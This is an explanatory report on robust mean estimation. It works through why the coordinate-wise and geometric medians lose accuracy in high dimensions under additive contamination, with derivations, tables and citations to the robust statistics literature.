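# Why coordinate-wise and geometric medians lose accuracy in high dimensions when data is poisoned by addition

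## What are these medians, and what does poisoning by addition mean?

Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, studies estimates that stay near the truth when part of the data is wrong. Its standard problem is to estimate the mean of a distribution from a sample of points in d dimensions, where each point is a list of d numbers. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats this as the prototype of all statistical inference, partly because larger procedures such as linear regression contain it as a step. The wrong points may occur naturally, as is common in biological data, or come from somebody who wants the estimate to fail. Machine learning researchers call the second case data poisoning, and the poisoned points can be training examples or the gradients used to train a model.

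The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are two simple alternatives to the average. Both are practical to compute and tolerate bad points that would ruin an average. But the error that a few bad points can cause grows with the number of dimensions.

### The average and one bad point

If clean data has variance at most 1 in every direction, the average of n points in d dimensions is typically within about √(d/n) of the true mean. Kamath notes that no estimator improves on this rate by more than a constant factor.

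A single added point can move the average anywhere. Suppose n clean points have average c, and an adversary wants to move it to g. The adversary adds one point at (n + 1)g − nc. The sum of all the points is then (n + 1)g, and dividing by n + 1 gives g. Collecting more clean data does not help, because the adversary only has to put the point further out. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in terms of voting. If a group averages its members' vectors, any one member can dictate the result.

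### Two medians in several dimensions

In one dimension the median is the middle value. The **coordinate-wise median** applies this rule to each coordinate separately. For points x₁, …, xₙ, its j-th coordinate is

m_j = median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ), for j = 1, …, d.

The **geometric median** starts from another property of the one-dimensional median, which is that it minimises the sum of distances to the data. It is the point m that minimises

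‖x₁ − m‖ + ‖x₂ − m‖ + … + ‖xₙ − m‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The average minimises the sum of the *squares* of these distances, and the squares are what give a remote point its leverage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer a mechanical picture that will be useful later. Imagine that every data point pulls m towards itself with a force of one unit, however far away it lies. The geometric median is the place where the pulls cancel, so (unless m coincides with a data point) the unit vectors (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ add up to zero.

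Four clean points sit at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an adversary adds a fifth on the diagonal.

| Estimate | Clean points only | Fifth point at (10, 10) | Fifth point at (1,000, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (200, 200) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Geometric median | (0, 0) | (0.58, 0.58) | (0.58, 0.58) |

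To find the coordinate-wise median, take the clean values in each coordinate, which are −1, −1, 1, 1. Their median is 0, by the convention of averaging the two middle values. The fifth point makes the list −1, −1, 1, 1, 10, which has a median of 1.

By symmetry, the geometric median lies on the diagonal, at some distance r from the origin. The pulls of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) cancel, and the bad point pulls outward with force 1. The other two corners are each at distance √(r² + 2), and each pulls back along the diagonal with force r/√(r² + 2). The forces balance when 2r/√(r² + 2) = 1, so r² = 2/3 and r is about 0.82, or 0.58 in each coordinate. This result does not depend on how far away the bad point is.

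Rotating the picture by 45 degrees puts the clean points on the axes and the bad point far up the vertical axis. The geometric median rotates with the data, so it stays 0.82 from the centre. The coordinate-wise median returns to (0, 0), its value without the bad point. The coordinate-wise median's error therefore depends on how the attack lines up with the coordinate axes, which an adversary usually knows.

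### Adding points and replacing points

One bad point in five is a heavy dose. To reason about smaller doses and unlimited data, statisticians use a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, known as **additive contamination** or Huber contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write it as a mixture:

P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

Here X is the clean distribution, N is any distribution the adversary chooses, and P is the distribution of the observed data. Each observed point comes from X with probability 1 − ε and from N otherwise. The contamination fraction ε is a share of all the points, so ε = 0.01 means about 10 bad points among 1,000. The adversary cannot delete or alter clean points. This fits an attacker who can add data to a collection but has no access to what others contributed.

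Much of the literature proves its guarantees against a stronger adversary. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects the n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Its extra powers are seeing the data and removing points. Seeing the data matters little when data are plentiful. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that any method that withstands an adversary who cannot see the sample also withstands one who can, provided the method is run on a random subset of a polynomially larger sample. Removing points does change the numbers, as the one-dimensional case below shows, but it is less damaging than adding them. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's 2022 textbook, points out that deleting one point can shift an average substantially only if the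 clean data already contained an extreme value.

An adversary who can replace points can also carry out, at least approximately, any attack that works by only adding them. A weakness found under additive contamination is therefore more serious than one that requires replacing points.

### How far the ordinary median moves

Let the clean data be standard normal in one dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the adversary put every added point far to the right. The median of the mixture is the value t with half of the total probability to its left. Only clean data lie there, so

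(1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, which gives Φ(t) = 1/(2(1 − ε)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. The adversary cannot do better. Moving the added points further right changes nothing, and moving any of them to the left of t brings the median back towards 0.

For small ε, the right-hand side exceeds one half by about ε/2. The normal density at its centre is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, so the median must move about (ε/2)/0.399, or 1.25ε, to cover that much probability. At ε = 0.01, the exact shift is 0.0127.

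An adversary who can also remove points can move them from the left half to the right. The condition then becomes Φ(t) = 1/2 + ε, and the shift is about 2.5ε, twice as large as with addition alone. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives both results in terms of quantiles, with an unavoidable shift from the 50th percentile of ε/(2(1 − ε)) for its weaker adversaries and ε for its "malicious" one.

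| Contamination fraction ε | Shift of the median, additions only | Shift of the median, replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0127 | 0.0251 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.674 |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

These shifts remain even with unlimited data, and a finite sample adds sampling noise. The median of n clean standard normal values typically misses the mean by about 1.25/√n. With 10,000 values the noise is 0.0125, roughly equal to the 0.0127 shift from 1% contamination. With a million values the noise falls to about 0.001, but the shift stays the same. Kamath calls the part that does not shrink the "cost of contamination". This report uses the term **contamination error** for the Euclidean distance between the estimate and the true mean that remains even with unlimited data.

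Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber with showing that the one-dimensional median has the smallest worst-case error of all equivariant estimators of location, a class that includes the usual estimators whose output shifts when the data shift. The problems in high dimensions therefore don't come from the one-dimensional median itself.

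### Breakdown point and contamination error

In the table, the shift stays modest until ε approaches one half, then grows without bound. That threshold is the **breakdown point**, the smallest fraction of bad points that can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. The average has a breakdown point of zero. Both medians have a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions. No reasonable estimator can do better, because when half the points are bad, it can't tell which half is clean.

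If clean points are in the majority, the middle value of every coordinate lies within the range of the clean values, so the coordinate-wise median is bounded. The geometric median is bounded too. Seen from a location extremely far away, the clean points all lie in nearly the same direction, so their pulls add up to almost (1 − ε)n units. The bad points can pull against them with at most εn units. When ε is below one half, these forces cannot balance, so the geometric median cannot be that far away.

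In *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices* (1991), Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw gave the exact number of points the adversary must replace in a finite sample of n as (n + 1)/2, rounded down. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) argues that their proof overlooks samples in which several points tie for the smallest sum of distances. The objection looks correct, but it matters little for data in two or more dimensions, because ties can occur there only if all the points lie on one line, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note.

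A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the error is finite, though papers often cite it as strong protection. At ε = 0.01, an estimator with this breakdown point might be off by 0.01 or by 10,000. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that no minority of participants can move the geometric median wherever it likes, but that in some configurations a single participant can misreport and bring the result closer to their own target by an arbitrarily large factor.

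Adrover and Ruiz recommend using the whole curve of worst-case error against ε, which becomes infinite at the breakdown point. They say people usually neglect this curve because it is hard to derive. For small ε, the worst-case error is approximately ε times the curve's slope at zero, which is 1.25 for the one-dimensional median under additive contamination. An estimator with a lower breakdown point can be more accurate than one with a higher breakdown point. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the example of the Tukey median, a third kind of median, which breaks down at one third under additive contamination of normal data in two or more dimensions but is far more accurate than the coordinate-wise median when d is large and ε is small.

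### Distance and spread in many dimensions

Intuitions from the plane mislead badly when d is large. Two facts about a standard normal point in d dimensions, which has d independent standard normal coordinates, correct most of these intuitions.

Such a point lies at distance about √d from its mean. Its squared distance is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with average 1 and variance 2, so the sum is d give or take √(2d). Taking the square root gives a distance of √d give or take 0.7, whatever d is. With d = 1,000,000, nearly every point lies between 998 and 1,002 from the mean, even though each coordinate is typically within 1 or 2 of its own mean.

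Second, two independent points are nearly orthogonal as seen from the mean. Their inner product, x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, is a sum of d terms with average 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √d. Dividing by the two lengths, whose product is about d, gives a cosine of typical size 1/√d. In a million dimensions that is 0.001, so the angle typically differs from 90° by about 0.06°. By the Pythagorean theorem, the two points are then about √(2d), or 1,414, apart.

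An added point 1,000 units from the mean is no further out than the clean points, so discarding distant points will not catch it. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the central difficulty of the subject is that outliers in high dimensions can move the mean a long way even though no single one is recognisable as an outlier.

Real data seldom spread equally in all directions. The **covariance matrix**, a table with d rows and d columns, describes how they spread. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means, so the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. The matrix also determines the variance along any direction, which is the variance of the data after projecting every point onto a line in that direction.

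The **total variance** is the sum of the coordinates' variances (the trace of the covariance matrix), which equals the average squared distance of a point from the mean. The **largest directional variance** is the variance along the direction in which the data spread most (the top eigenvalue). The four corners of the square above have variance 1 in every direction, so their total variance is 2 and their largest directional variance is 1. Moving (1, 1) and (−1, −1) out to (3, 3) and (−3, −3) stretches the square along one diagonal. Each coordinate then has variance 5, so the total variance is 10. The largest directional variance is 9, along the stretched diagonal, which is more than the variance of either coordinate. The variance across that diagonal is still 1.

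A standard normal distribution in a million dimensions has a total variance of 1,000,000 and a largest directional variance of 1. An error bound stated in terms of total variance can look much like one stated in terms of largest directional variance, even though the two quantities here differ by a factor of a million.

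## How can a few added points move the coordinate-wise median so far?

In one dimension, added points that make up 1% of the combined dataset can shift the median of standard normal data by at most t = 0.0127. In d dimensions, they can cause that shift in every coordinate at once, because each added point has a value in every coordinate.

### From one coordinate to d

Let the clean data be standard normal in d dimensions with mean zero, and let the adversary put every added point at (M, M, …, M) for some large M. In the first coordinate, a share 1 − ε of the values is standard normal and a share ε equals M. This is the one-dimensional problem again, so the median of the first coordinate is t. The same holds for the other coordinates, and the coordinate-wise median is (t, t, …, t). By the Pythagorean theorem, its distance from the true mean is

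√(t² + t² + … + t²) = t√d.

No other distribution of added points does more damage, because the added points always make up a share ε of the values in each coordinate and so can't shift any coordinate of the median by more than t in either direction. The worst-case contamination error is therefore exactly t√d, or about 1.25ε√d for small ε.

The contamination fraction ε limits the number of added points, but each point can be bad in every coordinate, so the adversary does not have to divide ε among the coordinates. If each added point could be bad in only one coordinate, each coordinate would contain a share ε/d of bad values and its median would shift by about 1.25ε/d. The total error would then be about 1.25ε/√d, which falls as d grows.

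| Dimensions d | Worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median, ε = 0.01 | Best possible worst-case error, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 1.27 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 400 | 0.013 to 0.018 |

The last column comes from *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), who measure error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below about ε/2, and they construct one that guarantees about ε/√2. When two standard normal distributions have means that are close together, their total variation distance is about 0.4 times the distance between the means, so these errors correspond to distances of about 1.25ε and 1.77ε between the estimated and true means,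 regardless of d.

A finite sample adds sampling noise to the error. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, show that the worst-case squared error of the coordinate-wise median is of order d/n or dε², whichever is larger. The best possible order is d/n or ε², whichever is larger, so only the contamination term has the extra factor d. They also show that contamination outweighs sampling noise once the number of bad points exceeds order √n for the coordinate-wise median, or order √(dn) for the best estimator. For 100 million points in a million dimensions, ignoring constants, these thresholds are 10,000 and 10 million bad points.

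### Does a small error in every coordinate matter?

An error of 0.0127 per coordinate is negligible for some purposes, however many coordinates there are. It matters little, for example, to someone who wants a million separate averages and will use each on its own. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the coordinate-wise median does well if error means the largest error in any single coordinate.

The small errors in each coordinate become a problem when the estimate is used as a single location. They all have the same sign, so they add up along the diagonal, the direction that points equally along all the coordinate axes. Clean data projected onto the diagonal have standard deviation 1, as they do in every direction. When d is a million, the estimate (t, t, …, t) lies 12.7 standard deviations out along this line, further than any clean point in a realistic sample.

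*Lecture 3* (2025), from the University of Washington's course notes on robust statistics, justifies preferring Euclidean distance here by noting that a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation. The coordinate axes then have no special status, so an error along the diagonal matters as much as one of the same length along an axis.

### The half-normal example

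The added points at (M, M, …, M) can shift the median even when M is small, so they need not be far enough out for a careful analyst to discard them. The median of each coordinate depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so any M above 0.0127 causes the full shift. With M = 0.02 and d = 1,000,000, the added points lie only 20 units from the true mean, while the clean points lie about 1,000 units away, and the coordinate-wise median still moves by 12.7.

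Points that close to the centre are suspicious too. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes a tight cluster at about the same distance as the clean points, such as one at (1, 1, …, 1). Such a cluster is easy to notice because it contains thousands of nearly identical points.

The **half-normal example** avoids this as well. Let d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01. To make an added point, the adversary draws a point from the clean distribution and removes every minus sign. This does not change the squares of the coordinates, so added points have exactly the same distribution of lengths as clean points. No single coordinate identifies an added point either, because its value there might be 0.3 or 1.6, and many clean points have such values. The only trace in a coordinate's histogram is that 50.5% of the values are positive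 instead of 50%.

To find how far the median moves, note that a half-normal value falls below a positive number m with probability 2Φ(m) − 1. The median of one coordinate therefore satisfies

(1 − ε)Φ(m) + ε(2Φ(m) − 1) = 1/2, which gives Φ(m) = (1/2 + ε)/(1 + ε).

At ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is 0.51/1.01, or 0.50495, and m is 0.0124. Multiplying by √d = 1,000 gives a total error of 12.4, which is 98% of the worst case.

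A half-normal value has mean √(2/π), about 0.798, and clean values have mean 0, so each coordinate of the average moves by 0.01 × 0.798 = 0.00798. The total error is about 8.0.

So the median does worse than the average it was meant to replace. For small ε, its error is about π/2, or 1.57, times as large. An added value shifts the average in proportion to its size, and these values are small, about 0.8 on average. For the median, their size hardly matters as long as they lie to the right, so they shift it almost as far as values at infinity would.

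| Added points (ε = 0.01, d = 1,000,000) | Distance from true mean | Average moves by | Coordinate-wise median moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (0.02, …, 0.02) | 20 | 0.2 | 12.7 |
| Half-normal | about 1,000 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| All at (1, …, 1) | 1,000 | 10 | 12.7 |
| All at (1,000, …, 1,000) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 12.7 |

The median resists the attack in the last row, but that attack is crude, and a check on length would also have stopped it. When the adversary stays within the range of the clean data, the median does no better than the average in any of these cases.

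### Why the median misses the pattern

Looking at whole points would reveal the half-normal ones immediately. A clean point has about 500,000 positive coordinates, give or take 500, while all 1,000,000 coordinates of an added point are positive. Projected onto the diagonal, clean points fall within a few units of zero, and added points fall near 798. The added points therefore make the variance along the diagonal far too large, and better estimators use that excess variance to find them.

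The coordinate-wise median cannot use any of this. If we write the data as a table with one row per point and one column per coordinate, then shuffle each column independently, every column still contains the same values, so the coordinate-wise median does not change. But the shuffling scatters the added values over all the rows, so each row has about 505,000 positive entries and none stands out. Since the estimator gives the same answer for both tables, it cannot depend on anything that distinguishes them, including the fact that some of the original points lean the same way in every coordinate.

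In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) combine scores from a panel of language models, each of which rates a text on four or five attributes. A model that confuses the attributes can return scores that are plausible individually but not in combination. They choose the geometric median over the coordinate-wise median, partly because the latter treats the attributes separately. With five attributes, √d is only 2.2, so the growth of the error with dimension has little effect.

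### Unequal spreads

The formula t√d assumes that every coordinate has variance 1. Suppose instead that the clean data follow a general normal distribution in which coordinate j has variance σⱼ². Rescaling a coordinate rescales its median, so the largest possible shift in coordinate j is tσⱼ. The adversary can again reach all of these maxima at once by placing the added points far to the right in every coordinate. The worst-case error is

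√(t²σ₁² + … + t²σ_d²) = t × √(total variance).

Correlations between the coordinates make no difference, because the estimator never looks at two coordinates together.

A large d is therefore harmful only if the additional coordinates add much variance. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total variance stays below 1.65 however many coordinates there are, and the error at ε = 0.01 never exceeds 0.0163. Effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, captures this difference.

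Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, prove an upper bound of the same form. Their Lemma 3.4 states that, with high probability, the squared error of the coordinate-wise median on normal data is at most

C × ε² × (total variance),

where C is a constant. The exact formula above, once squared, has t² in place of Cε², and t² is about 1.57ε² for small ε. The lemma therefore has the right dependence on both ε and the total variance, and C cannot be smaller than 1.57. Their proof lets each coordinate shift by about 2.5ε, the figure for an adversary who can also remove points, which corresponds to a C of about 6.3. The sample needed is modest, of order (log d)/ε², because the noise only has to be small in each coordinate.

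Lai and colleagues use the coordinate-wise median only as a rough centre from which to measure distances, so that they can give less weight to faraway points in later steps. It is not their final answer. An error of 12.7 is harmless for this purpose, since the clean points are 1,000 units away.

### Other choices of axes

The constant C in the lemma and the total variance are the same for any set of perpendicular axes, so rotating the axes before taking medians does not change the worst case. Rotation can still greatly change the effect of a particular attack, as it did for the square in the plane.

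For the cluster at (1, 1, …, 1) in a million dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first one runs along the diagonal. Every added point then has first coordinate 1,000 and all other coordinates zero. The median shifts by 0.0127 in the first coordinate and not at all in the others, so the total error falls from 12.7 to 0.0127 with the same data and the same kind of estimator.

Many statisticians regard such dependence on the axes as a defect in itself. Adrover and Ruiz work with *affine equivariant* estimators, whose estimates shift, rotate or stretch in the same way as the data. The coordinate-wise median does this for shifts and for changes of scale along the axes, but not for rotations.

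The analyst does not know which direction the adversary has chosen, so cannot pick the favourable axes. Choosing axes at random does not solve the problem. The cluster's coordinates then become a mixture of positive and negative numbers, mostly between −2 and 2, and about 99% of them are further than 0.0127 from zero. Nearly every coordinate of the median therefore still shifts by the full amount, some up and some down, and the total error is about 12.6.

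Random axes help somewhat against the half-normal points, which no longer lie entirely on one side of zero in each new coordinate. The error drops from 12.4 to about 8.3. That is still slightly worse than the average's error, which is 8.0 in any axes.

### The coordinate-wise trimmed mean

Discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest is a common compromise between the average and the median. The **coordinate-wise trimmed mean** does this separately in each coordinate, removing a share β of the values at each end. β has to be at least ε, or an adversary could leave some arbitrarily large values in. Anderson and Phillips point out that the points removed in one coordinate don't affect which are removed in another. The method therefore drops individual values rather than whole points, and it has the same defect as the coordinate-wise median.

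The trimmed mean's error is largest when all the added points are far to the right. With ε = β = 0.01, trimming the right-hand end removes every added value but no clean ones, while trimming the left-hand end removes the lowest clean values. The average of what remains is 0.0272 in each coordinate. The error grows with √d at every trimming level, so in a million dimensions it is 27.2, about twice that of the median. Trimming 10% at each end reduces it to 16.3. As β approaches one half, the trimmed mean turns into the median and the error approaches 12.7.

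In the half-normal example, trimming 1% at each end slightly increases the error, to about 8.1. It removes about 20,000 of the million coordinates from a typical clean point and about as many from an added point.

Machine learning researchers use both estimators to combine gradients from many computers, some of which may be faulty or hostile. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting error rates as "order-optimal" for a broad class of problems. That description concerns the share of bad machines, the number of machines and the amount of data on each, but not d, which the summary rates leave out. In the full theorems, the bound for the median contains the square root of the gradients' total variance, which grows like √d in their linear regression example. The bound for the trimmed mean contains a factor of d, which is looser than the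 √d calculated above for a single estimate. Yin and colleagues say that the dependence on dimension may not be optimal and leave the search for better algorithms to future work.

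## Why does the geometric median have the same weakness?

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median uses distances between whole points and rotates with the data, so an adversary gains nothing from knowing the coordinate axes. But its worst-case error also grows like ε√d, because every point pulls on the estimate with equal strength, and in high dimensions almost all of a clean point's pull is perpendicular to the direction of the attack.

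### One vote per point

In the mechanical picture of the geometric median, every data point pulls with the same force and the pulls cancel. To derive this condition from the sum of distances, suppose we stand at a location y and take a tiny step of length h in some direction v, where v is a unit vector. A data point straight ahead gets closer by h, one directly behind gets further away by h, and one off to the side hardly changes its distance. In general, the distance to xᵢ shrinks by h times the cosine of the angle between v and the direction of xᵢ, which is h × v·uᵢ, where

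uᵢ = (xᵢ − y)/‖xᵢ − y‖

is the unit vector pointing from y to xᵢ. At the minimum no small step can shorten the total, so the sum of v·uᵢ must be zero for every v. That is possible only if

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = 0.

We can think of uᵢ as the pull of point i on the estimate y. This pull always has length one, however far the point is from y. For the average, the corresponding condition is that the vectors xᵢ − y sum to zero, so the length of a point's pull is its distance from y.

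Statisticians also call uᵢ the spatial sign of a point, because it keeps the direction and discards the length. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves that for elliptical distributions, which include the normal, the votes measured from the true centre do not depend on how the points' lengths vary. The geometric median therefore works even for data with infinite variance. On clean data from this family, it also targets the true centre, because every vote there is as likely as its exact opposite and the votes cancel.

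An adversary cannot make a vote longer, but still chooses the directions of the added points.

### Clean votes point in too many directions

Let the clean data be standard normal with d = 1,000,000. At the true mean, each clean point's pull on the geometric median is a unit vector directed toward that point. The squares of its million coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001, in size. Along any one direction, half of the clean points pull weakly one way and half pull weakly the other.

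Now place the estimate a distance m away from the true mean. The clean points should pull it back. A typical clean point lies √d from the true mean, almost at right angles to the line between the true mean and the estimate. The three locations form a right-angled triangle with short sides m and √d, so the clean point is √(d + m²) from the estimate. The part of its vote that points back towards the true mean is, on average,

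m/√(d + m²).

At m = 10 this is 0.01. The rest of the vote, which has length 0.99995, points in an unrelated direction, and other clean votes cancel it.

In one dimension, if the estimate is off by a small distance m, the clean points pull it back with an average strength of about 0.8m. In a million dimensions, the average pull is 0.001m, or 800 times weaker, because most of each clean point's pull is in directions unrelated to the error. The added points' pull doesn't weaken this way, because the adversary can make them all pull in the same direction.

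The argument uses the normal distribution only to establish the triangle. *Robust clustering in high dimensional data using statistical depths* credits Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) with showing that high-dimensional points are nearly equally far apart even when they aren't normally distributed, provided their moments meet certain conditions. The influence of clean points is therefore diluted in the same way for many other distributions.

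### Where the votes balance

Let the adversary place all the added points far away in one direction. Their votes then have an average length of 1 in that direction and make up a share ε of the total. The clean votes make up the remaining 1 − ε. The estimate comes to rest where

(1 − ε) × m/√(d + m²) = ε.

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in m² gives m²[(1 − ε)² − ε²] = ε²d. The square bracket equals 1 − 2ε, so

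m = ε√d/√(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000,000, the error is 10.1. In a sample of a million points, the pulls on the median balance at this error. The 10,000 added points contribute a total pull of 10,000 in the attacked direction, and each of the 990,000 clean points contributes about 0.0101 in the opposite direction, which also comes to 10,000.

No other choice of added points moves the geometric median farther. Their combined pull is at most a share ε of the total, while the pull of the clean points grows steadily as the estimate moves away from them. Beyond a distance of 10.1, the clean points' pull is stronger than any pull the added points can produce.

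For small ε the error is about ε√d, compared with 1.25ε√d for the coordinate-wise median. In one dimension the two estimators are the same, and the constant is 1.25 for both. For the geometric median it falls to 1.13 in two dimensions and approaches 1 as d grows. That advantage of about 20% does not last for large ε:

| Contamination fraction ε | Worst-case error of the geometric median, d = 1,000,000 | Worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median, d = 1,000,000 |
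|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| 0.10 | 112 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 354 | 431 |
| 0.40 | 894 | 967 |
| 0.49 | 3,460 | 2,060 |

The order reverses at a contamination fraction of about 0.43.

### The earlier attacks again

The half-normal points, which are clean draws with their minus signs removed, all lean towards the diagonal, though they do not lie in exactly the same direction. The unit vector from the true mean towards an added point has a component of √(2/π), or about 0.8, along the diagonal, so the attack should achieve about 80% of the worst case. Solving exactly for the point where the unit vectors balance gives an error of 8.03.

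The average's error on the same data is 7.98. To see why the two are so close, we can rearrange the condition on the votes into

y = (x₁/r₁ + … + xₙ/rₙ)/(1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ),

where rᵢ is the distance from y to xᵢ. The geometric median is thus a weighted average in which each point's weight is one divided by its distance from the estimate. In a million dimensions all the clean points are about 1,000 away, so they have practically equal weights. An added point that is also about 1,000 away receives the same weight as a clean one, and the geometric median turns into the ordinary average. The half-normal points do slightly better than that. Since the estimate has moved towards them, they are only about 994 away and get a little more weight than the clean points.

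| Added points (ε = 0.01, d = 1,000,000) | Average moves by | Coordinate-wise median moves by | Geometric median moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at (0.02, …, 0.02) | 0.2 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Half-normal | 8.0 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| All at (1, …, 1) | 10 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| All at (1,000, …, 1,000) | 10,000 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| All at (1,000, 0, …, 0) | 10 | 0.0127 | 10.1 |

The weights also explain the first and fourth rows. Points at (1,000, …, 1,000) are a million units away and have one thousandth of a clean point's weight, so they count as if they were 1,000 units away. Points at (0.02, …, 0.02) are only 20 units from the true mean and about 10 from the estimate, so they have about 100 times the weight of a clean point. The geometric median limits the influence of remote points but greatly increases that of points close to the estimate.

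In the last row, where the attack is along a single axis, the geometric median's error is about 800 times that of the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes, so this attack affects it the same way as an attack in any other direction.

The geometric median is computed from whole points, but it makes little use of the angles between them. Seen from the true mean, any two half-normal points are about 50° apart, while clean points are almost exactly 90° apart. Shuffling each column of the data table independently, as we did for the coordinate-wise median, destroys this pattern completely. The shuffle left the coordinate-wise median unchanged, and it changes the geometric median only from 8.03 to 7.98.

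Outliers do far less harm when their directions are unrelated. Suppose the 10,000 added points in a sample of a million lie in independent random directions. Each pulls on the geometric median with a unit vector, and these vectors mostly cancel. Their sum typically has length √10,000, or 100, instead of the 10,000 it would have if they all pointed the same way. That moves the geometric median by about 0.1, well below the sampling noise of about 1 from the clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the harmful case as a "conspiracy" of outliers that all cause errors in approximately the same direction.

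*Robust clustering in high dimensional data using statistical depths* reports that a clustering method based on the geometric median coped better with outliers and noise in data such as gene expression measurements than a method based on k-medians. Outliers in such data presumably don't all lie in the same direction, as an adversary's can, so the result is good evidence about naturally noisy data but only weak evidence about poisoned data.

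### An attack along a direction with no spread

Lai and colleagues prove that the geometric median's error grows with √d, using an example where this failure looks especially avoidable. They write n for our d, the dimension, and η for our ε, the noise fraction.

The clean data are normal with mean zero and variance 1 along every axis except the first, where the variance is zero. Every clean point therefore has first coordinate 0. The adversary places all the added points on the first axis, at distance a = d from the true mean. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, 99% of the data have first coordinate 0 and 1% have first coordinate 1,000,000.

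The coordinate-wise median is correct here, while the average is off by 10,000. The median of the first coordinate is 0. In every other coordinate, the clean values are symmetric about 0 and the added values equal 0, so the median is 0 there too.

For the geometric median, the first step is to reduce the problem to a single unknown. Flipping the sign of any coordinate other than the first leaves the distribution unchanged, so the minimum must lie on the first axis, at some distance t from the true mean. A clean point is √(t² + x₂² + … + x_d²) from that location, and an added point is a − t away. The average distance is therefore

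(1 − ε) × E√(t² + x₂² + … + x_d²) + ε(a − t),

where E stands for the average over clean points. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

E[t/√(t² + x₂² + … + x_d²)] = ε/(1 − ε).

The left-hand side is the average clean vote pulling the estimate back. It rises with t, so we can show that the solution is large by finding a large t at which the left-hand side is still smaller than the right.

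Lai and colleagues try t = αε√d, where α is a small constant. The sum x₂² + … + x_d² has average d − 1, and the probability that it falls below d/2 is exponentially small in d. Ignoring that event, the left-hand side is at most αε√d/√(d/2), which is about 1.41αε. With α = 0.5, for example, this is 0.71ε, less than the required ε/(1 − ε). The clean points are still losing at this distance, so the geometric median must lie further out. Its error is at least a constant times ε√d. (Their own constants are somewhat looser, which does not affect the result.)

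If we use the typical value of the sum instead of d/2, the equation becomes the one solved above, and the error is again 10.1. The error is the same for any distance a greater than 10.1, not just a = d, because an added point's vote is the same.

Every clean point has a first coordinate of 0, yet the geometric median's first coordinate is 10.1. The clean data has zero spread in that direction, so the error is infinite relative to the spread. If the first coordinate were the only one, the geometric median would be the ordinary median and would make no error. The other 999,999 coordinates cause the failure because the clean points are spread out along them, so each clean point pulls the median mostly in those directions and only weakly along the first coordinate.

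The example also shows that the √d in the formula stands for the distance from a typical clean point to the mean. For a normal distribution with unequal variances, the square root of the total variance replaces √d, as long as a few directions don't account for most of that variance. Guarantees without d, such as those in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023), contain quantities of this kind instead.

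The coordinate-wise median has zero error here because the adversary attacked along a coordinate axis. If we rotate the whole dataset so that the attacked direction becomes the diagonal, the coordinate-wise median's error rises to 12.7, while the geometric median's error stays at 10.1.

### Finite samples

Lai and colleagues assume that the estimator sees the whole distribution. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, state a version for samples from an ordinary standard normal distribution. If the number of samples is at least a constant times

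(d + log(1/τ))/ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − τ an adversary can corrupt the sample so that the geometric median has an error of order ε√d. They give no separate proof and refer to the proposition by Lai and colleagues.

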